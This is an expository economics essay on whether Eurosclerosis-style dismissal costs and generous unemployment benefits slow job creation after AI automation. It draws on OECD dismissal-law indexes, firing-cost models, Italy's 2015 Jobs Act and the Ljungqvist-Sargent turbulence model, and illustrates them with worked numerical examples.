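# Eurosclerosis and the pace of job creation after AI automation

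## What Eurosclerosis meant

Eurosclerosis is a diagnosis from the 1980s that strict labour rules and generous unemployment benefits kept Europe from creating jobs even while its output grew. Does it also predict how slowly new jobs follow when automation, particularly AI, raises productivity in the sectors most exposed to it? The answer may differ for dismissal laws and unemployment benefits, because they affect different people at different times.

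### The word and its date

The term dates from 1985, though some popular accounts place it in the 1970s. That year the Institut für Weltwirtschaft in Kiel published *Eurosclerosis* (1985), an eighteen-page discussion paper in English by the German economist Herbert Giersch, who also made the case in the Financial Times that January. *Eurosclerosis 2.0 in a Changing World* (Wunsch and Langenus, 2026), a policy paper from the National Bank of Belgium, credits him with coining the term in 1985. By December of that year the term was familiar enough in Canada for Gut (1985) to give a speech to the Empire Club in Toronto, *Eurosclerosis: Fact or Fiction?*, arguing that it looked more like fiction.

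The idea may be a few years older than the title. Boltho's *Western Europe's Economic Stagnation* (1993) describes a thesis "already fashionable in the early 1980s". Giersch had also been writing against European pessimism for some time. The volume that contains his *Europas Wirtschaft unter Anpassungszwang* (1986) collects essays from 1977 to 1985, which may be where the earlier date came from. Or people may have confused the date of the word with the decade it describes.

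### The facts it had to explain

Unemployment was lower in Europe than in the United States in every year from 1960 until the end of the 1970s, according to Jackman's *European Unemployment* (1998), which uses a weighted average of 14 European countries. By 1979 the gap had nearly closed, with American unemployment at 5.8 per cent. After the second oil shock, both rates climbed to around 9.5 per cent in 1982 and 1983. American unemployment then fell back within the span of a normal business cycle, while European unemployment kept rising. A European Parliament resolution on the Community's economic strategy in 1985 put it at 11.1 per cent. In Jackman's data, the European average was above 10 per cent in every year from 1993 to 1997, by which time it was more than twice the American rate.

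Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so employment figures are a useful check. Schettkat (2004) reports that American employment rose 73 per cent, from 78.7 million in 1970 to 136.2 million in 2000, while the share of working-age Americans with a job rose from 62 to 75 per cent. German employment rose from 26.6 to 36.3 million, but reunification in 1990 accounts for much of that. The employment rate is the fairer comparison, and Germany's fell from 69 to 65 per cent.

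A little arithmetic connects these figures to growth. To a close approximation,

employment growth = output growth − growth in output per worker.

Between 1960 and 1973 European output grew by more than 5 per cent a year, on Wunsch and Langenus's figures, while output per worker grew by 4.5 per cent, according to *Europe's Prospects for the 1990s* (Giersch, 1989). The difference implies that employment grew by about half a percentage point a year. Afterwards output growth fell to just above 2 per cent and productivity growth to about 2 per cent, which implies almost no employment growth while the population was growing strongly. These estimates are rough because the two sources cover slightly different countries and years, but they suggest that Europe also created few jobs during the boom, when it did not need many.

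The European average also hides large differences between countries, which make a single diagnosis for Europe harder to defend. In 1987 unemployment was 2.3 per cent in Sweden, 6.3 in Germany and 10.6 in Britain. Ten years later the order had reversed, with Sweden at 10.2, Germany at 9.7 and Britain at 7.1. In both 1985 and 1990, the United States would have been about halfway down a list of European countries ranked by unemployment, and Jackman notes that many of the most regulated European economies had the lowest rates.

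### The diagnosis, narrow and wide

The argument starts with dismissal costs, which are the money, time and perhaps court case involved in ending a job. They make a new job more expensive than its wage, because the employer also takes on the risk of paying to end it. Unemployment benefits raise the reservation wage, which is the lowest pay at which a person out of work will accept a job. Someone who earned 2,000 euros a month after tax and now draws 1,400 in benefit would be only 100 euros a month better off in a job at 1,500, and many people would hold out for something better. On this reasoning, when demand grows, firms hire fewer people than they otherwise would, because labour is expensive and unemployed people find the available jobs unattractive.

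Jackman, setting out this view, links the two sides. Most European governments broadened benefits or made them more generous over the period, and many paid for their social legislation by taxing employment directly, which made workers even more expensive to employ.

In the version of Eurosclerosis that entered policy debate, as Schettkat describes it, growth did not extend to the labour market because the labour market was overregulated. Schettkat thinks serious international comparison has failed to support this explanation.

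Giersch's own version was much broader. In 1989 he described Eurosclerosis as a label for "economic inflexibility in the trap of slow growth and high unemployment", so slow growth was part of the complaint from the start. Job protection was one of many causes he listed. Others included wages that had outrun productivity, more expensive energy and pollution control, higher taxes, inflation that had driven capital into housing, and new government barriers to trade. He did not list unemployment benefits, and the closest he came was to remark that people had come to see the welfare state as oversold and overexpanded.

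Giersch argued that labour had become too expensive relative to capital, so European firms invested in making existing jobs more productive instead of creating new ones, and they looked for cheaper processes more than for new products. They also shed their least productive workers, which made the productivity figures look better. He warned that aggressive wage policy pushes firms into process innovations "that destroy jobs before new ones emerge". In this account, a rigid labour market drives firms to automate. AI, by contrast, comes from outside the labour market and reaches all the rich countries at roughly the same time. The open question is how a rigid labour market then affects the jobs that ought to follow.

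Giersch's main remedy was wage restraint, along with deregulation and lower taxes. By 1989 he thought Europe was ready to grow in the 1990s at close to its 1960s pace, a forecast that is hard to reconcile with Jackman's unemployment figures for the mid-1990s. Governments instead chose the Single European Act of 1986. Wunsch and Langenus regard it as the pivotal response and describe it as a programme to remove barriers to the movement of goods, services, capital and people by 1992 and to limit state aid. It largely left dismissal law and benefits unchanged. Schoefer (2025) revived the diagnosis in *Eurosclerosis at 40*, arguing that Europe's labour markets remain largely unreformed.

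### How strict is dismissal law?

Employment protection means the laws on notice, severance, consultation and unfair dismissal that make ending a job costly or slow. The standard measure is an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which runs from 0 for the least restrictive rules to 6 for the most. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026) presents the latest edition, which covers the rules in force in 36 countries on 1 January 2025.

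For the dismissal of one person on an open-ended contract, the OECD gives equal weight to four things:

- the procedure an employer must follow before or when giving notice;
- the length of notice and the amount of severance pay;
- how broadly the law defines unfair dismissal, and what the courts impose for it;
- how easily a worker can bring a claim.

A second score covers the dismissal of 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. The overall figure is then

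overall strictness = 5/7 × individual dismissals + 2/7 × collective dismissals.

The index includes notice periods and severance pay. On average across these countries, a worker with four years in the job gets 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months' pay in severance. After 20 years, the averages are about 2.7 months' notice and 3.7 months' severance pay. American law grants the four-year worker neither, while in Türkiye the two together come to six months' pay. The index also includes procedural delays. Employers wait an average of 30 days before giving notice of a mass dismissal, compared with nine days when dismissing one person for economic reasons.

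The United States and Denmark both score low. All the common-law countries rank in the bottom half, and about two-thirds of the civil-law countries that belong to both the EU and the OECD rank in the top half. Georgieff's descriptions of the rules in nine countries show that the scores reflect quite different obstacles.

| Country | What an employer faces |
|---|---|
| United States | No statutory notice or severance at four years' tenure; no outside consultation before mass dismissals; workers can have years to file a claim |
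| Denmark | Light rules on individual dismissal; a worker must file a claim before the dismissal takes effect |
| Sweden | Consultation or authorisation even for one economic dismissal |
| Norway | Consultation with employee representatives, unless the worker refuses it |
| Finland | Consultation or authorisation even for one economic dismissal |
| Netherlands | Approval of every dismissal by the public employment service or a court |
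| Germany | If the works council objects and the worker sues, the worker can stay on until the final ruling |
| France | Validation by the labour authorities of mass dismissals in firms with 50 or more employees |
| Italy | Strict rules on open-ended contracts, with temporary contracts still widespread |

The index covers only medium-sized and large private firms. It leaves out the length of court proceedings, since slow courts can deter workers from suing as well as employers from dismissing. Georgieff advises caution over small differences between countries, because most of the underlying information is qualitative. A country's score can also stay the same when its rules change. The OECD's *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a shorter brief that accompanies the chapter, describes a 2020 Dutch reform that strengthened severance rights for people with short tenure and weakened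 them for people with long tenure, leaving the Dutch score unchanged.

An index from the Lithuanian Free Market Institute, a think tank that favours looser rules, at least puts the same two countries at the flexible end. EPICENTER's *Free to Work* (2019) reports Denmark and the United States as the most flexible of the index's 41 countries, and France and Luxembourg as the least flexible.

### Benefits, and the Danish exception

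The usual measure of generosity is the replacement rate, unemployment benefit as a share of previous earnings. *Labor Market Policies in High- and Low-Interest Rate Environments* (2024), a study of 11 euro-area countries, uses the after-tax version, the proportion of net in-work income that a person keeps when unemployed. The worker in the example above, who receives 1,400 euros in place of 2,000, has a replacement rate of 70 per cent. The duration of the benefit also matters, because someone who can receive 70 per cent for only six months is under much more pressure to take a worse job than someone who can receive it for three years.

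Benefits and dismissal rules do not move together. In the same 11 countries, over the years the study covers, employment protection loosened everywhere except Belgium, while benefits mainly rose everywhere except Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. So in eight countries, dismissal rules became less rigid, in Giersch's terms, while benefits became more generous. A single measure of "rigidity" that added the two together could easily show no change.

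Denmark is the clearest case of a country that combines loose dismissal rules with generous unemployment benefits. Its dismissal rules are near the American end of the scale, but its unemployment insurance replaces up to 90 per cent of an insured worker's earlier pay for up to two years. Most American states replace about half, for at most 26 weeks. Both systems cap the payments, which matters for AI because a well-paid programmer who loses a job keeps a much smaller share of earlier income than a shop worker does. The Danish combination of easy dismissal, generous benefits and active help in finding work is called flexicurity. Economists often measure the help in finding work by public spending on it per unemployed person, relative to GDP per head.

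Denmark is therefore a useful test. If dismissal costs hold back job creation, Danish employers should behave rather like American ones. If benefits do, Denmark should resemble its more heavily regulated neighbours. The test is imperfect because the active help could offset some of the effect of the benefits, but it is better than any comparison of "Europe" with "America".

### What AI exposure measures

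AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Researchers split an occupation into its tasks and commonly count a task as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes without any loss of quality.

As an illustration, suppose an accounts clerk has ten tasks of equal weight. AI could plausibly halve the time for seven of them, which gives the clerk an exposure of 0.7: entering invoices, matching payments to orders, coding expenses, flagging duplicates, drafting reminders, answering routine queries and preparing the monthly summary. AI would help less with the other three: settling a dispute with a supplier, getting a manager to approve an odd payment, and walking an auditor through the files.

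The clerk's job can score 0.7 even if the firm uses no AI. The firm may keep its invoices in a system that no AI tool can read. Its managers may distrust the output, or see little point in buying software that frees up an employee they cannot easily dismiss. Researchers also tend to score American task lists and apply the results to other countries, so the clerk gets the same 0.7 in Copenhagen, Milan and Chicago. If clerks' jobs then change differently in the three cities, other factors must explain the difference, including how soon firms adopt the tools and how soon new jobs appear once they have.

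## How dismissal costs change hiring and firing

An employer hiring an accounts clerk today has to consider that AI may do most of the clerk's work within a year or two. If it does, the employer may want to end the job, and the cost of doing so depends on the country. That cost makes the firm slower to dismiss a clerk it already has and, according to the Eurosclerosis diagnosis, more careful about hiring one.

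Dismissal costs reduce both hires and departures. The number of jobs grows by hires minus departures, so it may end up higher or lower, depending on which falls more. Turnover, which is hires plus departures, must fall, so the labour market adjusts more slowly.

### A hire that AI may undo

Suppose training a new clerk costs a firm €8,000, and the clerk earns the firm €10,000 after wages in the first year. The clerk earns it another €10,000 in the second year unless AI takes over the task, which happens with probability p. In that case, the firm loses €20,000 on the clerk's wages unless it dismisses them.

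If dismissal is free, the firm's expected profit from hiring is

−8 + 10 + 10 × (1 − p) = 12 − 10p.

If dismissal costs 25, the firm would rather keep the clerk and lose 20, so the expected profit is

−8 + 10 + 10 × (1 − p) − 20p = 12 − 30p.

The table shows this calculation for three values of p. Its last two columns show how many clerks still have jobs in year two for every 100 openings of this kind.

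| Chance that AI takes over | Profit, free dismissal | Profit, dismissal cost of 25 | Jobs in year two, free dismissal | Jobs in year two, dismissal cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 3 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 7 | −3 | 50 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, the dismissal cost turns an expected profit of 7 into an expected loss of 3, so the firm does not hire. Yet a firm that already employs a clerk when AI arrives keeps the clerk, because dismissal would cost more than keeping them. At p = 0.1, the firm hires with or without the dismissal cost. The cost deters hiring only when p is above 0.4, where it eliminates the year-two jobs. Below 0.4, it raises the number of jobs in year two, although some of the clerks no longer have profitable work to do.

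Dismissal costs deter hiring most when the future of the task is uncertain. A firm that can dismiss freely can end a job that becomes unprofitable. If dismissal is expensive, the firm must either keep the worker at a loss or pay the dismissal cost, so hiring becomes less attractive as bad outcomes become more likely or more severe.

In this example, the firm never pays the 25 because it either keeps the clerk or never hires one, so figures on severance payments would miss the whole effect. The result also depends on the firm having no other work for the clerk. If the firm could move the clerk to other work and lose only 5, the expected profit at p = 0.5 would be 4.5 and the firm would hire despite the dismissal cost. That possibility matters for AI, which often takes over only some of a person's tasks.

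### The range in which firms do nothing

In *Firing Costs and Labour Demand: How Bad is Eurosclerosis?*, Bentolila and Bertola (1990) worked out the same problem for a firm whose demand changes from year to year. They found Eurosclerosis to be less severe than the name suggests.

Let V be the value today of everything an extra worker is likely to earn the firm above the wage. The firm counts distant years for less, both because money later is worth less than money now and because the worker may have quit by then. Let H be the cost of hiring and training someone, and F the cost of dismissing them. The firm then follows a simple rule:

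- if V is at least H, it hires;
- if V is −F or lower, it dismisses;
- anywhere in between, it does nothing and lets its workforce shrink as people quit.

With a hiring cost (H) of 8 and a dismissal cost (F) of 25, a firm would keep a worker whose expected value net of wages (V) is −15 but would not hire one with a V of 5. If dismissal were free, the firm would dismiss the first worker. A higher dismissal cost widens the range of V in which the firm neither hires nor dismisses, so demand has to change more before the firm does either.

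The dismissal cost also affects hiring, because V includes the bad years in which the firm would be stuck with the worker, but this effect is usually weaker than the effect on firing. Suppose a firm might face a dismissal cost of 25 in ten years' time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that is worth about 15 today. If one worker in ten quits each year, there is only about a one-in-three chance that the worker will still be there. The firm therefore counts the full 25 when it decides whether to dismiss, but only about 5 when it decides whether to hire, and less still if it allows for the chance that it will never want to dismiss the worker.

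Using realistic values, Bentolila and Bertola found that dismissal costs reduce firing more than hiring and slightly increase average employment in the long run. They thought high dismissal costs, combined with slower, less certain growth and fewer people quitting, could still help explain how employment behaved in the largest European countries after the first oil shock.

Bell (1996), in *Adjustment Costs, Uncertainty and Employment Inertia*, shows that higher dismissal costs can shift the point at which firms start firing much more than the point at which they stop hiring. She took Bentolila and Bertola's estimates of dismissal costs, which were high for France and low for Britain, and raised them further. In the French case, the workforce size at which a firm starts dismissing people rose by 9.7 per cent, while the size up to which it hires fell by only 0.28 per cent. In the British case,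 the changes were 2.6 and about 0.5 per cent.

Bell also found that uncertainty made the effect on hiring even smaller, which seems to contradict the example of the clerk. The two cases involve different kinds of uncertainty. In Bell's model, demand can jump suddenly, but the jumps bring it back towards normal, so a firm in trouble has good reason to keep its staff and wait. A firm has less reason to wait when AI has taken over a task, because the task is unlikely to come back.

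The effect on hiring is small in these models partly because dismissal is far in the future. The dismissal cost of 25 counts for about 5 when it is ten years away, but for about 21 if AI may take over the task next year. Bentolila and Bertola's result is therefore a weak reason to expect little effect on hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI.

### More jobs or fewer?

Bentolila and Bertola looked at a single firm and took the wage as given. Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, modelled a whole economy in which some firms grow while others shrink, and matched the model to data on individual firms. They found that a tax on job destruction equal to one year's wages reduces employment by about 2.5 per cent, or a million jobs in a country with 40 million jobs. The tax also lowers productivity, because people stay in firms where they produce less than they could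 elsewhere.

*How Do Layoff Costs Affect Employment?* (Ljungqvist 2002) attributes the disagreement between the two models to opposing effects of layoff costs. These costs raise employment by making workers change jobs less often, so that fewer are between jobs at any moment. They lower employment by keeping workers in the wrong jobs and by reducing what people gain from working. They can lower it further if they strengthen workers' bargaining position. Models in which workers and firms take time to find each other give more weight to the first effect, so they tend to show higher employment.

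Even for a single firm, higher dismissal costs don't always raise employment as they do in Bentolila and Bertola's model. *A Model of Labour Demand with Linear Adjustment Costs* (Bentolila and Saint-Paul, 1992) assumed that a firm's luck in one period doesn't affect its luck in the next. Higher dismissal costs then made the firm less willing to hire and to fire, but its average workforce could rise or fall. *The Detrimental Effect of Job Protection on Employment* (Cahuc, Malherbet and Prat, 2019) concludes that job protection reduces employment in France.

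These models give no good reason to expect dismissal rules to have the same effect on the number of jobs in all countries and periods. Their predictions about turnover are much more consistent. Strict dismissal rules should slow the move from old jobs to new ones, whether or not a country ends up with fewer jobs.

### Why severance pay differs from legal costs

Edward Lazear, an American labour economist, pointed out in 1990 that severance pay need not deter hiring. Suppose the dismissal cost in the example is 15 instead of 25, and all of it goes to the clerk. If AI takes over, the firm now dismisses the clerk, since paying 15 is better than losing 20. At p = 0.5 the expected severance is 7.5, which turns the profit of 7 into a loss of 0.5, so the firm does not hire.

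But the clerk can expect to receive that same 7.5. If the clerk accepts 7.5 less pay in the first year, in effect paying for the severance in advance, the firm's expected profit returns to 7 and the clerk is, on average, no worse off.

If the firm spends the 15 on lawyers and procedure instead, the clerk gets none of it and so has no reason to accept lower pay. The firm still expects a loss of 0.5 and does not hire. Bertola notes that job security laws often impose costs of this second kind, such as notification and negotiation, which are expensive for the firm but pay dismissed workers nothing.

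The measure that Bentolila and Bertola used to estimate dismissal costs, which Bell reproduces, contains both kinds:

expected cost = notice + (1 − a) × severance + a × [(1 − u) × (severance + legal costs) + u × (award + legal costs)]

Here a is the chance that the worker sues, and u is the chance that the court finds the dismissal unfair. Suppose notice comes to two months' pay, severance to three, legal costs to four and an award for unfair dismissal to twelve. If one worker in five sues and half of them win, the expected cost is 6.7 months' pay. Legal costs make up only 0.8 of a month and the rest goes to the worker, so a flexible wage could in principle offset most of the total. However, the formula leaves out managers' time and the output a firm loses while the procedure runs.

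On this measure, the expected cost of a dismissal in France was more than three and a half times the British figure, and in both countries it rose by about a third between the late 1970s and the early to mid-1980s. Bell repeats Bentolila and Bertola's warning that these are only rough estimates. Recent figures for large firms also differ widely between countries. Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, collected 250 restructuring plans and put the employee-related cost at 31 months' average salary in Germany and 7 in the United States. The German figure is well above the one-year tax in Hopenhayn and Rogerson's model, but the two are not equivalent, because much of what a firm spends on restructuring may go to the workers.

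Lazear's argument also holds only if wages can fall. A minimum wage or a collective agreement may prevent this, and a young clerk with no savings may be unable to take a pay cut now in return for a possible payment later. Boeri and Garibaldi (2019), in *A Tale of Comprehensive Labor Market Reforms*, treat pay in small Italian firms as fixed because central bargaining sets it. Where wages are fixed, even pure severance pay can deter hiring.

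### Do stricter rules slow the labour market?

The evidence on turnover mostly supports the theory. *Dismissal Protection and Worker Flows in OECD Countries* (Bassanini and Garnero, 2012) examines hiring and departures in 23 industries across 24 countries. It assumes that dismissal law should matter most in industries that normally adjust by laying people off, and little in others. It then compares the gap between the two kinds of industry in strict and lenient countries, which removes any national difference that affects all industries equally, such as the state of the economy.

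Where dismissal rules were stricter, fewer people moved between employers in the same industry, and the drop was largest for moves into permanent jobs. Stricter rules had no significant effect on how many people left for another industry or ended up out of work. The data did not separate dismissals from resignations, so part of the drop may come from people choosing to stay where they were. AI could make it even less common for a clerk, for example, to move to another firm in the same industry if it takes over the same tasks in every firm at once.

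The rule that mattered most was reinstatement, where a court can order a firm to take back a dismissed worker. Procedural requirements may matter much less. Bassanini and Garnero cite studies from Germany, Portugal and Sweden that found no significant effect from exempting small firms from some of the rules, possibly because the exemptions mostly covered procedure. But when Britain cut the time new employees had to wait for protection against unfair dismissal from 24 months to 12 in 1999, the workers who gained protection became less likely to lose their jobs.

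Some older evidence suggests the effect is not large. Bell reported that comparative studies had found no significant difference between Europe and the United States in how fast employment adjusted. But she also noted that in countries with high dismissal costs, employment fluctuated less over ordinary business cycles and recovered more slowly after long recessions.

### What happens when uncertainty rises

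The clerk example implies that strict dismissal rules harm hiring most when employers are unsure about the future. *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Uncertainty Shocks on Labor Market Dynamics* (Choi, Furceri and Yoo, 2024) comes closest to testing this across countries. The paper uses data on 31 industries in 22 countries between 1970 and 2020, and measures uncertainty by how much each country's stock market swung over the year. To separate uncertainty from bad news, it counts only the swings that growth, inflation and share returns could not explain.

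A typical rise in uncertainty cut total hours worked by about 0.15 per cent in the same year. Nearly all of the fall came from fewer people in work rather than shorter hours per worker. This fits the theory, because a firm can cut hours and restore them later at little cost, whereas a hire is expensive to reverse. Employment falls even if firms stop both hiring and firing, because they don't replace the people who quit.

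Choi and colleagues then split the countries by the OECD index of dismissal rules. Countries with strict rules accounted for most of the fall in employment, while the fall in countries with lenient rules was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The two groups of countries in this simple comparison differ in many ways besides dismissal law. Comparing industries within the same country and year reduces that problem. Employment fell by about 0.15 per cent more in industries that rely heavily on layoffs than in those that rarely use them. The industries that rely on layoffs did not react unusually strongly to an ordinary fall in output, which suggests that uncertainty itself was responsible. But this second test is based on how much an industry depends on layoffs, so it provides less evidence about dismissal law.

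The study had no separate figures for hiring and firing, so it cannot show directly that employers stopped recruiting. Stock market swings are also a rough proxy for uncertainty about whether AI will take over a particular task. Still, the pattern across countries is consistent with the example.

### Italy makes dismissal cheaper

Before Italy's Jobs Act of 2015, a firm with more than 15 employees that lost an unfair dismissal case generally had to take the worker back and pay the wages missed during the trial. Boeri and Garibaldi put the cost at up to 36 months' pay, even for a new hire. Courts ordered reinstatement in only about 3,000 cases in a typical year, but Boeri and Garibaldi argue that the risk strongly deterred firms from hiring permanent workers.

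For permanent contracts signed from 7 March 2015, Italy's Jobs Act replaced reinstatement after unfair dismissal, in most cases, with a payment based on length of service. The payment was four months' pay during the first two years in the job and rose to 24 months' pay after 12 years. Existing employees kept their old protection, and little changed for firms that stayed at 15 employees or fewer.

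Two months earlier, the government had also introduced a large hiring subsidy. A firm of any size that gave someone a permanent contract was exempt from social security contributions for that person for three years, up to 8,060 euros a year. The subsidy excluded anyone who had held a permanent job in the previous six months.

The two policies had different eligibility rules, so their effects can be separated. A firm with ten employees could get the subsidy but gained almost nothing from the new dismissal rules. A firm with 30 employees that hired someone straight from another permanent job came under the new dismissal rules but got no subsidy. *Hiring Subsidies and/or Firing Cost Reduction?* (Sestito and Viviano, 2017) uses records from the Veneto region and attributes about 25 per cent of permanent hires to the subsidy and 6 per cent to the dismissal rules. The published version, *Firing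 costs and firm hiring* (Sestito and Viviano, 2018), attributes about 8 per cent to the dismissal rules.

Cheaper dismissal increased permanent hiring, but much less than financial incentives did. Larger firms also became slightly more willing to give a permanent contract to someone who had never worked for them. Sestito and Viviano think the effect came mostly from removing doubt about what a judge would decide, rather than from the lower average cost. They point out that the Italian economy was weak in 2015. Cheaper dismissal should create the most jobs in an upswing, when firms want to expand, so the same reform might have done more at a better time.

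Boeri and Garibaldi studied all private firms that had between 10 and 20 employees at some point in the two years before the reform. Dismissals also rose, though much less than hiring, and mostly in the larger firms, where the rules had changed. This is a weak test of the theory, because the new rules covered only recent recruits and most of the workforce kept its old protection.

*Firing Costs and Job Loss* (Pigini and Staffolani, 2022) followed the recruits for longer. Theory predicts that those on the new contract would be less likely to stay in work than those on the old one. About three and a half years later, they were just as likely to be in work, and in some comparisons more likely. One explanation, for which the study finds some evidence, is that firms began to choose recruits who were likely to be more productive.

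In 2018 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the new scale's limits on what judges could decide. Employers who had expected such a ruling would have had less reason to change their hiring in 2015.

### Temporary contracts

A firm can avoid dismissal costs by hiring someone for a fixed period. In the example, a one-year contract that ends when the firm learns whether AI can do the task brings the expected profit at p = 0.5 back up to 7, so the firm hires the clerk, who loses the job half the time.

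Suppose the law requires a permanent contract after the first year, and the clerk's task survives into year two but faces the same 50 per cent risk before year three. Keeping the trained clerk on a permanent contract has an expected profit of 10 + 5 − 10 = 5. Letting the clerk go and training a new temporary one has an expected profit of −8 + 10 + 5 = 7. The firm therefore replaces a trained clerk with a beginner, although keeping the clerk would have been worth 15 if dismissal were free.

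Costain, Jimeno and Thomas (2010) describe the same problem in terms of how productive a worker must be. The firm requires fairly high productivity to hire someone on a temporary contract, higher productivity to make the contract permanent, and the lowest to keep a permanent worker. If dismissal were free, all three thresholds would be the same. The gaps between them depend on how much dismissal costs.

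Suppose that a firm employs temporary workers only if their productivity is at least 80, offers permanent contracts only at 90 or above, and dismisses permanent workers only below 60. A temporary worker whose productivity drops to 75 loses the job, while a permanent colleague with the same productivity keeps theirs. Someone at 85 gets a temporary contract but has to leave when it runs out. The labour market may still adjust quite quickly, but mostly through the hiring and departure of temporary workers.

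From the end of the 1990s, Italian governments made temporary contracts easier to use without changing the rules for permanent ones, which economists call a two-tier reform. During the 2000s the share of employees on temporary contracts rose to about 13 per cent, but these contracts made up more than 60 per cent of new hires. Firms used them to cope with changes in demand and to try out new workers. Italy lost a million jobs between 2008 and 2014, and Sestito and Viviano report that the losses fell mainly on young people and temporary workers.

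The 2015 subsidy even increased temporary hiring, because it also applied when a firm made a temporary worker permanent. Many firms took people on for a trial period first and collected the full subsidy later. According to Bassanini and Garnero, three decades of experience in Spain suggest that wider use of temporary contracts increases movement between jobs but reduces productivity. If doubts about AI make firms reluctant to offer permanent contracts, young people looking for their first job are likely to suffer much of the harm, while permanent staff doing the same tasks stay in their jobs.

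## Unemployment benefits, economic shocks and Europe's record

Unlike dismissal costs, which influence employers, unemployment benefits influence people who have lost a job. They change which new jobs these people will take and how hard they look. The best-known theory about benefits concerns workers whose skills have lost their value, so it is especially relevant to AI.

### How benefits lengthen a job search

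Suppose someone out of work has a 50 per cent chance of a job offer each month, and the offers range evenly from €1,000 to €2,000 a month after tax. The chance of finding work in any month is then

chance of an offer × share of offers worth accepting.

In a simple example, an unemployed person has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a job offer each month. If they take anything above €1,200, they accept 80 per cent of offers, so their monthly chance of finding work is 40 per cent and their average wait is two and a half months. If a benefit leads them to hold out for €1,600, they accept only 40 per cent of offers and the average wait doubles to five months. If they also search less, so that offers come half as often, it doubles again to ten months.

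The longer search has some value. The person who holds out for €1,600 ends up with €1,800 on average, while the one who takes anything above €1,200 averages €1,600. Some of that difference may come from a job that makes better use of the person's skills.

A time limit on benefits can change behaviour well before anyone reaches it, because someone whose benefit runs out next month has little reason to refuse a job at €1,300.

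Unemployment benefits can also make employers slower to create jobs, even though they impose no direct cost on firms. Advertising a job costs money, so fewer vacancies are worth opening when more applicants turn jobs down or ask for higher pay.

### When displaced workers lose their skills

Generous benefits alone do not easily explain Europe's high unemployment, because Europe had both generous benefits and low unemployment in the 1960s. *The European Unemployment Dilemma* (Ljungqvist and Sargent, 1997; published in the Journal of Political Economy in 1998) argues that such benefits do little harm until people who lose their jobs also lose much of their skill.

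A clerk who earned €2,000 after tax might receive an unemployment benefit of €1,400 after losing the job. If the clerk's skills are worth as much as before, new jobs might pay between €1,500 and €2,100, all more than the benefit. If the skills have lost value, offers might range from €1,000 to €1,500, but the benefit stays at €1,400 because it is based on the old wage. Only one in five offers then exceeds the benefit, and none by more than €100.

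Ljungqvist and Sargent put this into a model economy. Workers gain skills on the job, taking nearly eight years on average to double their productivity, and lose them twice as fast when unemployed. In one version, people who are laid off receive about 70 per cent of their former earnings for as long as they are out of work, unless they refuse a job that pays at least that much. The other version has no benefits. They then varied how much skill workers lose immediately when laid off, a loss they call turbulence.

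| Turbulence (their index) | Unemployment, with benefits | Unemployment, no benefits | Average weeks out of work, with benefits | Share of unemployed out of work a year or more, with benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.95% | 6.28% | 13.3 | 1.3% |
| 0.02 | 7.13% | 5.81% | 13.7 | 5.8% |
| 0.03 | 8.84% | 5.77% | 17.5 | 23.5% |
| 0.04 | 14.87% | 5.73% | 31.8 | 55.6% |

In calm times the benefits add less than one percentage point to unemployment. The first increase in turbulence makes little difference, but the last adds six points. At 0.05 the model has no stable outcome, because unemployment and the taxes that fund benefits keep pushing each other up. A country could therefore run generous benefits for decades without much trouble and learn little about how they would work after a large shock.

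A single shock can also do lasting damage. Ljungqvist and Sargent simulated a two-week shock in which layoffs rose to 20 times their normal rate and everyone laid off lost all their accumulated skills. Unemployment jumped by about 16 percentage points with or without benefits. It soon fell back in the economy without benefits, as people took worse-paid jobs and started learning again. Later, in the economy with benefits, the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for at least a year reached 49.5 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent in the economy without them.

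Some of this damage did not show up in productivity figures. A year after the shock, output per employed worker had fallen by 4.7 per cent in the economy with benefits and by 7.2 per cent in the one without. The fall was smaller with benefits because fewer of the people who had lost their skills were back at work.

The model's unlimited benefit was close to European practice at the time. In 1994 a single German worker in the fourth or fifth year of unemployment received 63 per cent of former net earnings, including housing benefit, compared with 73 per cent for a Dutch worker and 9 per cent for an American. The model is a poorer guide to systems that stop paying after two years, as Denmark's does. In its calm version, people with and without benefits found work at similar rates for about the first two years, and the rates diverged only later.

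This part of the Eurosclerosis diagnosis is the closest to displacement by technology. Ljungqvist and Sargent named new information technologies, the shift from manufacturing to services and growing international competition among the causes of turbulence. A clerk who loses a job in a recession can often wait for a similar one. If AI takes over the clerk's tasks in every firm, there may be no similar job to wait for, and years of experience lose much of their value at once.

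The theory, however, covers only some of the people AI might affect. New workers in the model qualify for no benefits, so it doesn't explain why a graduate looking for a first job would turn down offers. Caps on benefits also weaken the effect for well-paid staff such as programmers. Ljungqvist and Sargent thought of it as a model of blue-collar workers.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s ended up earning about 25 per cent less than before. Ljungqvist and Sargent could reproduce the pattern only by picking out the worst-hit workers in their simulation, 19 out of 629. They took this as a sign that turbulence was greater in reality than in their model, and that benefits might therefore do more harm than they had calculated.

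More recent European evidence complicates that conclusion. Bertheau et al. (2023), in *The unequal consequences of job loss across countries*, compared workers who lost long-term jobs in mass layoffs or closures. Earnings losses varied greatly across Europe and were smallest in Scandinavia, where earnings were about 10 per cent below their old level after five years. Scandinavian benefits are generous, so generous benefits do not necessarily cause large and lasting losses for displaced workers.

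### The argument over people who quit

Ljungqvist and Sargent assumed that only people who were laid off suffered a sudden loss of skills. In 1998 Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, suggested that fear of skills becoming obsolete was making employees accept smaller pay rises in return for job security. That fear may also make people reluctant to quit.

Den Haan, Haefke and Ramey, in *Turbulence and Unemployment in a Job Matching Model*, added the possibility that people who quit also risk losing skills, and reached the opposite result. This risk discourages workers from quitting, so fewer pass through unemployment, and greater turbulence can lower the unemployment rate. The result holds even if quitters face only about 5 per cent of the risk that laid-off workers face.

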